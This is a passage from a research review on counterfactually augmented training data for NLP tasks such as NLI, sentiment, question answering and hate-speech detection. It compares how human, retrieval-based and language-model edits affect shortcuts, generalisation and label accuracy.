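CAD might lack variety simply because it starts from fewer texts. With four edits per seed, the roughly 8,300 SNLI training examples describe only about 1,700 scenes, far fewer than an ordinary sample of the same size. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* counted the distinct word sequences in both samples.

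| Training data | Distinct words | Two-word sequences | Four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 unedited pairs | 6,200 | 30,400 | 60,200 |
| 8,300 examples of CAD | 4,800 | 21,600 | 42,500 |
| The 1,700 seeds alone | 3,500 | 13,000 | 21,500 |

By these counts, CAD's sequences of two or more words are about 70% as varied as an ordinary sample's. Adding the edits to the seeds nearly doubles the number of four-word sequences and also raises accuracy on MultiNLI. The lower variety would explain the learning curve without reference to which features editors changed, because training data that describes fewer scenes contains fewer different verbs, places and objects.

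One experiment by Khashabi and colleagues counts against this explanation. They kept the number of training questions at about 3,700 and varied the number of seeds, from a different seed for every question down to 951 seeds with up to three edits of each. Accuracy stayed about the same on two of their three test sets. If having fewer seeds were a serious handicap, cutting them by three quarters should have shown it. But the result may not carry over to NLI, because each BoolQ question comes with a whole paragraph and the edits to the questions are unusually varied.

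The number of seeds also can't explain the differences between edit types, because every single-type SNLI training set had 700. Models trained on phrase replacements did well on other types, while those trained on insertions did badly. The cause must be something about the edits themselves, whether their coverage, the labels they produce or the cues they introduce.

A fairer comparison for NLI would match the number of premises as well as the number of examples. SNLI makes this possible because its original writers produced three hypotheses for each premise, which was an image caption. Researchers could compare CAD with an SNLI sample that has equally few premises and several independently written hypotheses for each. If CAD still performed worse, its small number of premises would not be the reason.

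### Edited text as a different kind of text

Edited text may also differ from ordinary text in ways that have nothing to do with causal features. A small neural network that Kaushik and colleagues trained only on edited film reviews scored 89.1% on other edited reviews but 62.5% on originals. The same kind of network trained on an equal-sized set of originals scored 79.3% on other originals. The edited reviews must therefore be easier to classify, perhaps because editors tended to express opinions in more obvious words.

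In NLI, BERT trained on original pairs lost more than 30 points when the test pairs had edited premises. But a model that relied on the words editors left unchanged would fail on such pairs even if editors wrote like everyone else. Isolating the effect of style would require people to rewrite examples without changing the label.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They had professional annotators write three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. Some wrote from scratch, while others edited text already in the text box, which was either the premise or a similar sentence. Each method produced 8,500 examples, so the edited datasets had no fewer premises than those written from scratch.

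Editing greatly reduced shortcuts. A RoBERTa model that read only the hypothesis scored 57.9% on hypotheses written from scratch but 40.4% on those made by editing the premise. Yet the edited data wasn't more useful for training. The researchers trained RoBERTa on each dataset, then fine-tuned it on the eight language tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. It averaged 72.2 after training on freely written hypotheses, 69.6 after edited premises and 70.3 after edited similar sentences. With XLNet, another pretrained model, the differences were under one point.

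They suggest that an empty box encourages creativity that is useful in training data, and that shortcuts are a tolerable side effect. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 65.4% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, one of its largest drops, but that task is very small. On MultiNLI, the test most comparable to Joshi and He's, the data made by editing similar sentences did slightly better than the freely written data (82.6% against 81.5%), and the data made by editing premises did slightly worse (79.8%).

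The study also can't separate a loss of creativity from neglect, because both predict worse training data. Words that annotators kept from the text in the boxes appeared under all three labels, so they lost their association with any one label, just as unedited words do in CAD.

These accounts are compatible. Fewer scenes and strong pretraining can explain most of the learning curves and the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa. The differences between edit types most need an explanation based on what editors changed, and with a fairer baseline, the only difference left to explain is the poor results for insertions.

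### Question answering with generated edits

The closest repetition of the cross-type test gave nearly the opposite result. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) augmented 90,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real searches. For each question, a system retrieved a passage that nearly answered it, chose a new answer from that passage and generated a similar question with that answer. The researchers then separated edits that changed a question's subject, such as "Who directed *Jaws*?" to "Who directed *Alien*?", from edits that changed the information requested, such as "Who directed *Jaws*?" to "Who produced *Jaws*?"

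They trained T5, another pretrained model, on 52,000 edits of one kind and tested it on 1,000 manually checked pairs of each kind. The scores measure how often the model answered the edited question correctly when it had got the original right.

| Training data | Subject changed | Request changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| With changes of subject | 77.6% | 59.6% |
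| With changes of request | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| With 90,000 edits of all kinds | 76.2% | 66.1% |
| With 90,000 questions generated from random passages | 60.1% | 48.3% |

Training on one kind of edit raised the score on the other by seven to nine points. The researchers contrast this with Joshi and He's findings on NLI. Familiarity with machine-written questions doesn't seem to explain the gains, because training on questions generated from random passages lowered both scores.

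The difference probably has more to do with the task. In reading comprehension, the answer is a piece of the passage rather than one of a few fixed labels, so words that stay the same in both questions can't become tied to "entailment" or "contradiction". The cancellation that causes neglect in the linear model therefore has no direct equivalent. The retrieved passage also changes with the question, which makes the edits less minimal than those in SNLI.

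The results were less favourable on human-written edits. On a contrast set for QUOREF, a dataset about what names and pronouns refer to, the model trained on changes of request scored 43.1%, slightly below the 44.9% scored by the baseline, which was trained only on original questions. On pairs of similar questions from AmbigQA, it scored 49.2% and the baseline scored 51.7%. The model trained on all kinds of edits beat the baseline on both, with 48.9% and 55.9%. Variety seems to have helped, although that model also trained on 38,000 more edits.

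Like Joshi and He, the researchers found that edits were most useful when data was scarce. They fine-tuned the model on biomedical questions from BioASQ and counted how many answers matched exactly. With 1,000 real questions, 23.7% did. Adding 1,000 generated questions raised this to 26.8%, about the same as the 25.8% for 2,000 real questions.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the cross-type test on language models from 2025 or 2026. *COFFEQA* (2026), which uses counterfactual examples to train question-answering models, notes that fine-tuning large language models on such examples has received limited attention. Recent work mostly tests whether generated edits help overall.

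*Macro* (2026) used edits from Gemma 3 12B as extra training data for two multilingual classification tasks. Edits from the method that *Macro* proposes helped on both tasks, although ordinary fine-tuning had already achieved most of the possible improvement. Edits from a simpler method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. The tests used the original kind of data, so they don't measure whether the edits help on other domains or edit types.

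*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained models on edits generated by language models and tested them on edits made by people. On SIB200, a topic classification dataset, the edits generally improved accuracy in every language tested. Human and machine editors may well change different things, so this is some evidence that training on edits can transfer. But the study did not separate the edits by type, and assigning a topic to a sentence is a much simpler task than NLI.

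If Joshi and He's argument about pretraining is right, minimal edits should both help and harm today's models less, because these models learn from far more text than RoBERTa did. CAD adds less to RoBERTa than to BERT, which is consistent with a shrinking benefit, but RoBERTa's loss of nearly four points doesn't suggest that the harm shrinks too. Repeating the single-type experiment would take only 1,400 examples per model, and the SNLI edits are public.

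## Shortcuts that survive the edits and shortcuts the edits create

On tests where a shortcut points to the wrong label, minimal editing works well against shortcuts that editors leave in place, provided the edits make up enough of the training data. Most of the failures come from words that editors add or repeatedly change.

### Genre words and hypothesis-only cues

Kaushik and colleagues found that when they trained a linear classifier on either the original film reviews or the edited ones, its top predictors included words such as "romantic", "script" and "horror". When they trained it on both together, those words were no longer among the top predictors. The comparison covers only the highest-weighted words, so it shows that the weights of those words shrank, but not whether they reached zero.

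Words that look irrelevant to the verdict can still change along with it, although Kaushik and colleagues say that people never edited such words. Two of the words in question are "even" and "minutes". "Even" appears in their lists of the words editors most often removed and inserted, and one of their sample edits inserts "minutes".

Pairing could also fail if a model can tell edited reviews from originals. The model could then learn that "horror" indicates a bad review in an original and a good one in an edited text, and so keep using the shortcut. To check for this, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the two apart. BERT was right for 77.3% of reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. In NLI, no classifier did more than three percentage points better than always choosing the larger class. BERT could therefore follow such a rule for reviews, but it probably doesn't rely on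 it much, because its accuracy on Yelp was 89.4% after training on equal numbers of originals and edits, compared with 85.3% after training on the same total number of reviews, all originals.

For NLI, the main evidence comes from a small neural network that read only the hypotheses. After training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, it labelled 60.2% of the original test pairs correctly. After training on 8,300 examples of CAD, it labelled 44.0% correctly. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7%. The CAD contains five versions of each pair. The seed and the two versions with edited premises share a hypothesis but have three different labels, so a model that reads only hypotheses learns nothing from them.

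The model still scores nine points higher than it would by always guessing the most common label. The original hypotheses can't be the source of this lead, since each occurs once under every label. It more likely comes from the hypotheses that editors wrote. If so, editors' wording gives away the label in some of the same ways as the original writers' wording did. Kaushik and colleagues attribute the lead mainly to the original pairs, because accuracy fell to 32.4% when they trained on the edits alone. But without the original pairs, each original hypothesis appears only under the two labels it didn't originally have. Training on the edits alone therefore teaches the model the reverse of the old correlations, which would lower its score on ordinary pairs.

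### Too few edits

Kaushik and colleagues also added the 1,700 edited reviews to 19,000 original reviews instead of to 1,700 originals. The table shows accuracy on edited test reviews, where any shortcut the editor left in place points to the old label.

| Training data | Naive Bayes | SVM | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 originals | 42.8% | 60.9% | 68.0% | 64.3% | 88.3% |
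| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits | 48.4% | 76.2% | 79.5% | 84.6% | 93.9% |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits | 91.2% | 87.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 95.1% |

The edits are about 8% of the larger mixture, so by the linear model's factor an unedited word should keep about 84% of its covariance with the label. Naive Bayes roughly fits this. The edits raise its accuracy by 5.6 points to chance, only 12% of the way to its accuracy with the equal mix. It sets each word's weight from that word's own counts, so the unedited words, which far outnumber the edited ones, keep nearly all their influence.

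The other classifiers fit their weights jointly and recover more. The SVM gets 58% of the way to its equal-mix score, the Bi-LSTM 48% and ELMo 73%. This is consistent with the linear model, in which the weights on unedited features fall faster than their covariances with the label. BERT ends up 1.2 points from its equal-mix score, a gap that could easily be chance on 488 test reviews. It also did well on edited reviews before training on any, so it had less to unlearn.

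These scores somewhat overstate the role of shortcuts, because a model that uses opinions the editor left alone will make the same mistakes. The scores also don't show that dilution is harmful elsewhere, because Kaushik and colleagues ran their out-of-domain tests only on the equal mix. On original test reviews, four of the five classifiers did better with the larger mixture. BERT, for example, scored 93.2% with the larger mixture and 88.5% with the equal mix.

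Dilution matters more when the original dataset is large. Adding all 6,664 NLI edits to 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs would leave an unedited cue with about 98% of its covariance with the label. A human-edited set of this size can't remove the shortcuts from all of SNLI unless training gives the edits extra weight.

### When an edit removes a correlation

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, derive conditions under which editing removes the correlation between a word and a label. They set a strict standard. In a language-understanding task with two labels, no single word should predict either one, so each word should occur equally often under both. By this standard even "amazing" is an artefact in film reviews, because its meaning depends on context such as negation or sarcasm. (Here "amazing" would count as a causal feature, but the mathematics applies to any word.)

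They treat artefacts as the result of people rejecting some of the examples they think of. Suppose that whenever a writer thinks of a text that pairs a word with its less expected label, they discard it with probability *r* and try again. The word then appears under its expected label with probability 1/(2 − *r*), which rises from 1/2 at *r* = 0 to 1 at *r* = 1. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

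Even small imbalances can affect a model. Gardner and colleagues took ALBERT, another pretrained model, trained on ordinary SNLI, and gave it single words with the other sentence left blank. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it against the 50 with the weakest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the strongly linked words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The words included "there" and "near", which few people would list as shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

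Their analysis of editing uses two probabilities, both for edited texts that contain a given word:

- *s*: the probability that the edit changed the label
- *e*: the probability that the editor added the word, rather than finding it in the seed

If these are independent of each other and of the other features, rearranging their proof gives the share of the original bias that remains in the edited texts:

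(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*s*)

The bias disappears if *s* is one half or if *e* is 1. An *e* of 1 would require every occurrence of the word to be new, which isn't practical. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise changing the label in about half of all edits, and making sure that the rate doesn't depend on which words the editor changes.

Minimal edits always change the label, so *s* is 1. For a word that was already in the seed, the formula then gives −1, so the edited texts are as biased as the originals but in the opposite direction. Combining equal numbers of originals and edited texts cancels the bias. If the unedited originals count as edits that change nothing, *s* becomes the share of edited texts in the dataset, and the formula also reproduces the linear model's dilution factor.

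Gardner and colleagues measured *s* on the expert contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb. The median across words was 0.429 for BoolQ and 1 for IMDb. Many words in the original BoolQ questions had a detectable correlation with the answer, but almost none in the edited questions did. The edited IMDb reviews showed no such improvement. Gardner and colleagues take this difference as a sign of how much the editing procedure matters.

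However, they examined only the edited texts, whereas CAD includes the originals. Under the formula, with equal numbers of originals and edits, the IMDb edits would remove the whole bias of an unedited word, while the BoolQ edits, at the median, would leave about 57% of it. Edits that always flip the label are better for correcting a dataset that keeps its originals, while edits that flip it half the time are better for building a dataset from edits alone.

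The independence assumption is the weak point, and Gardner and colleagues say that human editing can't realistically meet it. Editors who add "not" to create contradictions violate the assumption, and they can introduce a shortcut even into a dataset that started without bias.

### Negation and word overlap

Joshi and He found that among SNLI hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", contradiction was already the most common label in the seeds and made up a larger share in the CAD. They then trained some models on CAD and others on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data, and tested them on two sets of examples in which negation is misleading.

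One set, a stress test, adds "and false is not true" to hypotheses from MultiNLI, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. Accuracy on this set was 57.5% after training on ordinary data and 49.6% after training on CAD. The other set contains MultiNLI pairs whose hypotheses include a negation but whose label is not contradiction. Accuracy on that set was 63.3% with ordinary data and 55.7% with CAD.

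Chance variation between training runs would not easily explain either difference, but neither measures the effect of negation alone. On MultiNLI as a whole, RoBERTa scored 3.8 points lower after training on CAD. If the models in these tests lost as much, about half of each drop may have nothing to do with negation. In the stress test, a model trained on minimal pairs might also overreact to any added phrase, because it has learned that a small change in wording usually changes the label. Joshi and He note that label-flipping edits make models more sensitive to small changes, while label-preserving edits keep them from becoming too sensitive. The natural MultiNLI pairs avoid this problem, so they are the better evidence.

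*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* reports a similar loss with a different comparison. RoBERTa trained on the full CAD did worse on the negation stress test than RoBERTa trained on the 1,700 seeds alone. The CAD contains all of the seeds, so adding the edits made the model less robust to negation, even though it improved accuracy on MultiNLI overall. On most other categories of difficult examples, CAD and an equal amount of ordinary data gave similar results.

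That result is a little surprising because the full CAD includes premise edits, which put each seed hypothesis under all three labels and should weaken the link between negation and contradiction. Either the negations that editors added outweighed this effect, or the model was too sensitive to the extra phrase.

A fairer test would compare how often the model wrongly predicts contradiction for non-contradictions with a negation and for those without one. Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison to screen for shortcuts before rewriting examples. In models trained on ordinary MultiNLI, they found that BERT relied on surface features associated with contradiction and RoBERTa did not. No published study appears to have applied their procedure to models trained on human edits. If RoBERTa became dependent on negation only after training on CAD, that would be strong evidence that the edits had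 created the shortcut. Other recent work, including *CoBA* and *SALAD* (2025), mainly proposes new ways to generate data that counters shortcuts.

The evidence on word overlap is weaker. Joshi and He found that among hypotheses with more than 90% of their words in the premise, entailment made up a larger share in the CAD than in the seeds. The edits that Kaushik and colleagues describe may explain this. An editor can make a hypothesis follow from the premise by deleting a detail the premise doesn't mention, such as "while camping", which raises the overlap. To stop it from following, an editor often adds something new, such as a soccer field, which lowers the overlap.

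But nobody has shown that this makes models rely on overlap more. Joshi and He tested models on the HANS examples where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow, and models trained on either kind of data got less than 10% right. The other RoBERTa study left similar examples out of its detailed results because its models consistently scored below 3% on them. These scores show that the edits didn't remove the shortcut. But models this inaccurate already treat overlap as proof of entailment nearly every time, so the test can hardly detect an increase.

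### Relying too much on the edited words

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a word that editors were right to change. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Females should not commentate on sport", which an editor made non-sexist by replacing "Females" with "AI". Only the first word differs between the two versions, so a word-counting classifier would learn that "females" indicates sexism and that saying who shouldn't do something is irrelevant.

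The sentence is sexist because it combines the gendered word with what the other half says. Changing either part would have made it not sexist, just as changing either the verb or the number would have made the pizza hypothesis false. The gendered word decides the label here, but it doesn't reliably predict the label in other posts, many of which mention women harmlessly. It is therefore a shortcut, which the edits create when they neglect the other half of the sentence.

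Sen and colleagues call edits that target the category itself construct-driven. These edits change emotional words in sentiment data, gendered words in sexism data and identity terms in hate speech data. Construct-agnostic edits make more general changes, such as adding a negation or a hedge. Sen and colleagues sorted the edits using word lists and found that 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word, while only 23% of the hate speech edits changed an identity term. The sexism edits only turn sexist posts into non-sexist ones, so editors could remove gendered words from sexist posts but did not write new sexist posts without them.

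Training on edits improved results on posts from other sources. BERT's F1 score on sexism, averaged over the two labels, rose from 0.56 to 0.66. In their 2022 follow-up, Sen and colleagues examined the mistakes behind such averages. They tested on posts from other sources that contain gendered words or identity terms, and on HateCheck, a collection of short test cases that includes many harmless uses of such terms. The table gives BERT's error rates. A false alarm is a harmless post that the model flags, and a miss is a harmful post that it doesn't flag.

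| Test | False alarms, originals only | False alarms, with edits | Misses, originals only | Misses, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gendered words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, posts with identity terms | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

False alarms rose in three of the four tests. With logistic regression, a simpler word-based classifier, they rose in all four. For sexism on HateCheck, for example, they rose from 32% to 60%. Misses fell in every test. In the first row, the edits led BERT to flag about 220 more harmless posts and catch about 365 more sexist ones.

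Part of the increase may therefore come from the models flagging more posts of every kind. To separate this from an effect specific to gendered words, Sen and colleagues would have needed to test harmless posts without such words, or to compare models adjusted to miss the same share of sexist posts. Whatever the cause, a moderation system built this way would wrongly flag more posts by people who mention their own identity or report abuse.

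The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where training with the edits cut BERT's false alarms from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues found that the model trained with edits handled sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" better. They suggest that the variety of the edits explains this, since 55% of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, so BERT could learn what people say about a group as well as which group they mention. However, the same model still raised more false alarms on ordinary posts with identity terms.

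Sen and colleagues also trained models on each kind of edit separately and on an equal mix, with edits making up 20% of the training data. On HateCheck, the models trained on construct-driven edits produced the most false alarms for both tasks. On posts from other sources, it was less clear which models produced the most. Sen and colleagues give exact figures only for posts from the same source as the training data, again restricted to those with gendered words or identity terms.

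| False alarms | Construct-driven edits | Construct-agnostic edits | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 35% | 23% | 25% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 15% | 2% | 12% |

The hate speech rows include only 40 harmless posts, so BERT's 8% is three posts. The mix produced fewer false alarms than construct-driven edits in every row, consistent with Sen and colleagues' argument for diverse edits. But construct-agnostic edits alone produced even fewer in three of the four rows, so the mix may have helped because it contained fewer construct-driven edits, not because it was more varied. Leaving those edits out altogether would have a drawback, though, because they were the more effective kind overall in the 2021 study, especially for sexism.

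## Collecting or generating more varied edits

If models neglect causal features because editors change too few of them, a wider range of edits to the same seeds should help. Researchers have tried to produce such edits with retrieved text, editing programs and large language models. Their results can test both this explanation and whether varied edits help, if the new edits differ from the old ones only in variety. However, more varied edits usually change more of the text too, and many have the wrong label.

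### Editing with retrieved text

*CORE* takes Joshi and He's finding about variety as its starting point and generates edits in three steps:

1. A search program looks through about 8 million sentences from IMDb, Amazon film reviews and Yelp for ones that relate to the seed but express the opposite opinion. The researchers trained it on the human-edited film reviews, so that it ranks a review's edited version above a paraphrase of the original.
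2. A filter drops determiners, conjunctions and punctuation from the retrieved sentences, which leaves a list of keywords.
3. GPT-3 edits the seed. Its prompt contains instructions similar to those that Kaushik and colleagues gave their workers, two worked examples and the keywords.

One seed review includes a complaint about a "lamentable 5 minutes of Arnie on the screen". Without retrieval, GPT-3 changed "lamentable" to "wonderful". Given keywords from a retrieved sentence about a "spectacular production", it changed the word to "spectacular". Both versions also reverse the remarks about the action, the camera work and the actors. In this example, retrieval changed GPT-3's word choice but not which opinions it reversed.

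The researchers trained DeBERTa, another pretrained model, on the full IMDb training set plus edits of the same 1,700 reviews. They tested it on tweets (Senti140), single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), Yelp reviews and two sets of human-edited IMDb reviews.

| Added to the IMDb training set | Senti140 | SST-2 | Yelp | Expert-edited IMDb | Crowd-edited IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
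| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieval | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| CORE edits | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| Retrieved sentences, not edited | 74.1% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 69.7% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 82.2% | 84.4% |

CORE's edits beat human edits by more than two points on the tweets and on SST-2. On Yelp the lead is smaller, and GPT-3 without retrieval does slightly better than CORE. But human edits are about two points ahead on both human-edited test sets. The seeds are the same throughout, so having more seeds can't explain CORE's lead.

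Less neglect of unedited features probably can't explain it either. There are only about 7% as many human edits (1,700) as original reviews. In such a mixture, the linear model's dilution factor implies that an unedited feature keeps about 87% of its covariance with the label, so the human edits can't have caused much neglect for CORE to repair.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the type of text matters a lot. Adding ordinary Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points, a very large effect for so little data. Retrieved sentences that nobody had edited did as well as human edits on SST-2 and Yelp, even though they aren't paired with the seeds in any useful way. Tweets and SST-2 sentences are short, IMDb reviews are long, and CORE feeds single sentences into its editor, so some of CORE's lead may come from exposing the model to shorter or more direct statements of opinion.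 CORE's search also draws on Yelp, so the Yelp test is not fully out of domain for it.

The researchers checked a sample of 100 edits and found wrong labels in 41% of the reviews and 40% of the NLI examples. They argue that gains despite this much noise show how important variety is. But variety was not the only advantage CORE's edits had over the human ones, which weakens the argument.

The evidence that CORE's edits are more varied also has problems. The paper reports a self-BLEU of 0.45 for CORE and 0.76 for human edits, but computes it between each edit and its original, so it measures how much each edit changed the text rather than how much the edits differ from one another. Normalised edit distance, which is 0.51 for CORE and 0.16 for human edits, measures much the same thing. CORE's edits also weaken the links between single words and labels. The z-score for "bad" is 10.5 with CORE's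 edits and 16.9 with human ones, and for "great" it is 11.2 and 19.4. But mislabelled edits would weaken these links too, because they put "great" into reviews marked negative. "Bad" and "great" are also causal features, so a weaker link isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Negations and antonyms

The NLI half of the study gives better evidence on variety because it includes counts of edit types. The researchers added 9,500 edits to MultiNLI, all of which switched the label between entailment and contradiction. GPT-3 without retrieval relied heavily on the simplest changes. Given the hypothesis that someone's taxes were $135, it wrote that they were not $135, while CORE wrote that they were probably over $135.

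Of the edits that fitted one of the Polyjuice types, 24% of GPT-3's were negations and 37% were word replacements. Retrieval lowered these shares to 15% and 23%, and raised the share of insertions from 12% to 28%. By comparison, about 3% of the human SNLI edits that Joshi and He sorted were negations. People were also writing neutral hypotheses, for which negation is less useful, so the gap overstates how much more GPT-3 depended on it. (About half of CORE's edits and over a third of GPT-3's fitted no type at all.)

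The difference carried over to HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap. DeBERTa scored 68.2% after training on MultiNLI alone, 64.4% with edits from GPT-3 alone added, and 72.6% with CORE's edits added. GPT-3 was the editor in both cases, so the retrieved words must have made the difference. This is the strongest evidence in *CORE* that repetitive edits do harm.

However, another experiment shows that bringing in outside words isn't enough. The researchers replaced the trained search program with TF-IDF, a standard method that finds texts sharing distinctive words with a query, and kept GPT-3 as the editor. The HANS score fell to 60.5%, lower than with no retrieval. This may be because TF-IDF finds sentences that share words with the seed, so the edits reinforce the overlap cue that HANS tests. The published counts of edit types don't include this version, so it's unclear whether its edits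 were also less varied.

Polyjuice, which Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues released in 2021, offers more direct control over the kind of edit. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), they built it by fine-tuning GPT-2 on existing datasets that pair original and edited text. The user picks a type of edit, such as negation or deletion, and can mark where in the sentence to make it, as *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) explains. In principle, a researcher could use Polyjuice to fill the gaps in a human-edited dataset one type at a time.

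In practice the control is uneven. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, requested all eight types of edit for a collection of sexist and hateful posts. The "shuffle" setting never returned anything, and word replacement was the most common result. Polyjuice also doesn't aim for a particular label, so people have to relabel its output. Its developers found that it left the label unchanged 40% to 63% of the time, depending on the task. The variety can also come from irrelevant material. *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences* (2024) reports that Polyjuice often introduced unrelated concepts, such as "dining room" and "Germany", when it was supposed to negate a sentence.

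*CORE* includes a small comparison with Polyjuice, in which the researchers trained DeBERTa on 4,000 SST-2 sentences and 2,000 edits from one method or the other. The model scored 84.7% on expert-edited IMDb reviews with Polyjuice's edits and 80.2% with CORE's. The gap was similar on crowd-edited reviews, but on unedited reviews and tweets from other sources, the scores were within about a point and a half of each other. Polyjuice made twice as many negations and word replacements as CORE in this comparison. If people had relabelled Polyjuice's edits, as is normally required before training on them, correct labels may have mattered more than variety on the edited tests.

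### Showing retrieved text to annotators

Retrieved text might also help people, who may fall back on "not" because they can't think of another edit. CORE had annotators edit the hypotheses of 200 MultiNLI examples in two conditions, with three retrieved sentences on screen or with none. Annotators in both conditions saw an instruction not to rely on negations and antonyms.

The hypothesis in one pair was that someone rarely calls by phone or webcam. An annotator working without help wrote that the person always calls. An annotator who had seen retrieved sentences wrote, "You run up a big bill on your phone calling me!" Across all 200 examples, edits made with retrieved text had a self-BLEU of 0.09 and a normalised edit distance of 0.77, compared with 0.31 and 0.48 for edits made without it.

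The comparison is hard to interpret because the two conditions used different kinds of annotators. Crowd workers who saw the retrieved sentences did poor work, so the researchers replaced them with computer science graduate students but kept crowd workers in the other condition. The students might have written more inventive edits even without the retrieved sentences. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the texts, and 200 examples would probably be too few to show a difference if they had.

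The edits made with retrieved text changed about three quarters of each hypothesis. An annotator who changes that much is close to writing a new hypothesis for the same premise, as annotators did for SNLI and MultiNLI. Such hypotheses may cover more causal features, but they are much less useful against shortcuts than minimal edits, because little of the original wording appears under both labels.

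### Larger edits

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) write a new sentence on the same subject with the opposite opinion, instead of minimally editing the original. They argue that small edits produce stilted text, such as a positive review praising a film as a "loose collection of intelligible analogies".

The method first picks out the words in the seed that match entries in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. These are mostly nouns, so they describe the subject without expressing an opinion. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on sentences of only one sentiment then writes the new text, using a search procedure that favours continuations containing the chosen words. One variant starts the new text with the seed's first word, and another keeps the longest opening that expresses no opinion. Given a complaint that the motorcycle is the worst part of a game, the first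 variant wrote that the best part of the game is the motorcycle chase sequence.

Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sentences from IMDb reviews and averaged the results over 30 runs. In the fairest comparison, every training set has 8,173 sentences, and all but one include 2,203 edits.

| Edits in the training set | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | Crowd-edited IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
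| Automatic antonym substitution | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% | 94.2% |
| New sentence, neutral opening kept | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| New sentence, first word kept | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Human minimal edits | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% | 96.1% |

The looser edits beat automatic antonym substitution on all three outside sources. They didn't clearly beat human minimal edits, which did better on Twitter, equally well on Amazon and slightly worse on Yelp. On SST-2, the looser edits did about a point better than the human ones, but the researchers had fine-tuned their GPT-2 models on SST-2, including its test sentences, so the generated text could have exposed the classifier to SST-2's vocabulary and style.

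Variety doesn't seem to explain the advantage over antonym substitution. The researchers measured variety as the share of two-word sequences that were distinct, which was 0.58 for antonym substitution, 0.49 for human edits, and 0.45 and 0.38 for the two new methods. But the new methods' sentences were far more fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, was 13 and 14, compared with 66 for antonym substitution and 19 for human edits.

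Howard and colleagues also checked label accuracy by reading 50 edits from each automatic method, counting ungrammatical text as a failure. They judged that 28% of the antonym substitutions had reversed the sentiment, compared with 40% and 46% in the two sets of new sentences. More than half the labels were doubtful even for the best method, though with a sample of 50 the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

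They also tested how close an edit should be to its seed. For each sentence, they generated several versions and built one training set from the closest and another from the most distant. Training on the closest versions gave 77.7% accuracy on Twitter and 92.0% on Amazon, compared with 77.0% and 91.5% for the most distant, with almost no difference on Yelp. These gaps are small but, with 30 runs, probably real. When the researchers removed the requirement to reuse the seed's concepts, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. That version's text was the most fluent of all, with a perplexity of 4.6, so fluency can't fully explain the method's success either.

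Keeping the edited text similar to the original probably still helps, because pairing the two cancels only the effects of the words they share. Larger edits may change more of the causal features, but they leave fewer shared words.

Editors could add variety without making larger edits by keeping each edit minimal and varying which causal feature they change, as in the linear model. CORE, the annotator study and Howard and colleagues' method all increased the size of the edits, so none of them isolates the effect of editing different features.

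### Human and language-model editors

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits from Polyjuice, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a smaller open model. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data from each source. For hate speech, human edits gave the best average results on posts from other datasets, while for sexism a mixture of human and automatic edits did best. ChatGPT's edits worked nearly as well as the human ones, but those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly.

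Much of this ranking comes from wrong labels. The researchers had assumed that every automatic edit flipped its label, whereas people had already checked the human edits. When two of the researchers read 100 edits per method for each task, they found that 57% of the automatic edits for sexism and 70% for hate speech had not flipped the label. ChatGPT failed 14% of the time for sexism and 42% for hate speech, which may be why it fell further behind on hate speech. Some of its refusals to write hateful text entered the training data with the label "hate". Flan-T5 often made changes that left the label the same, such as turning a claim that men are more willing to take risks than women into a claim that men are less willing.

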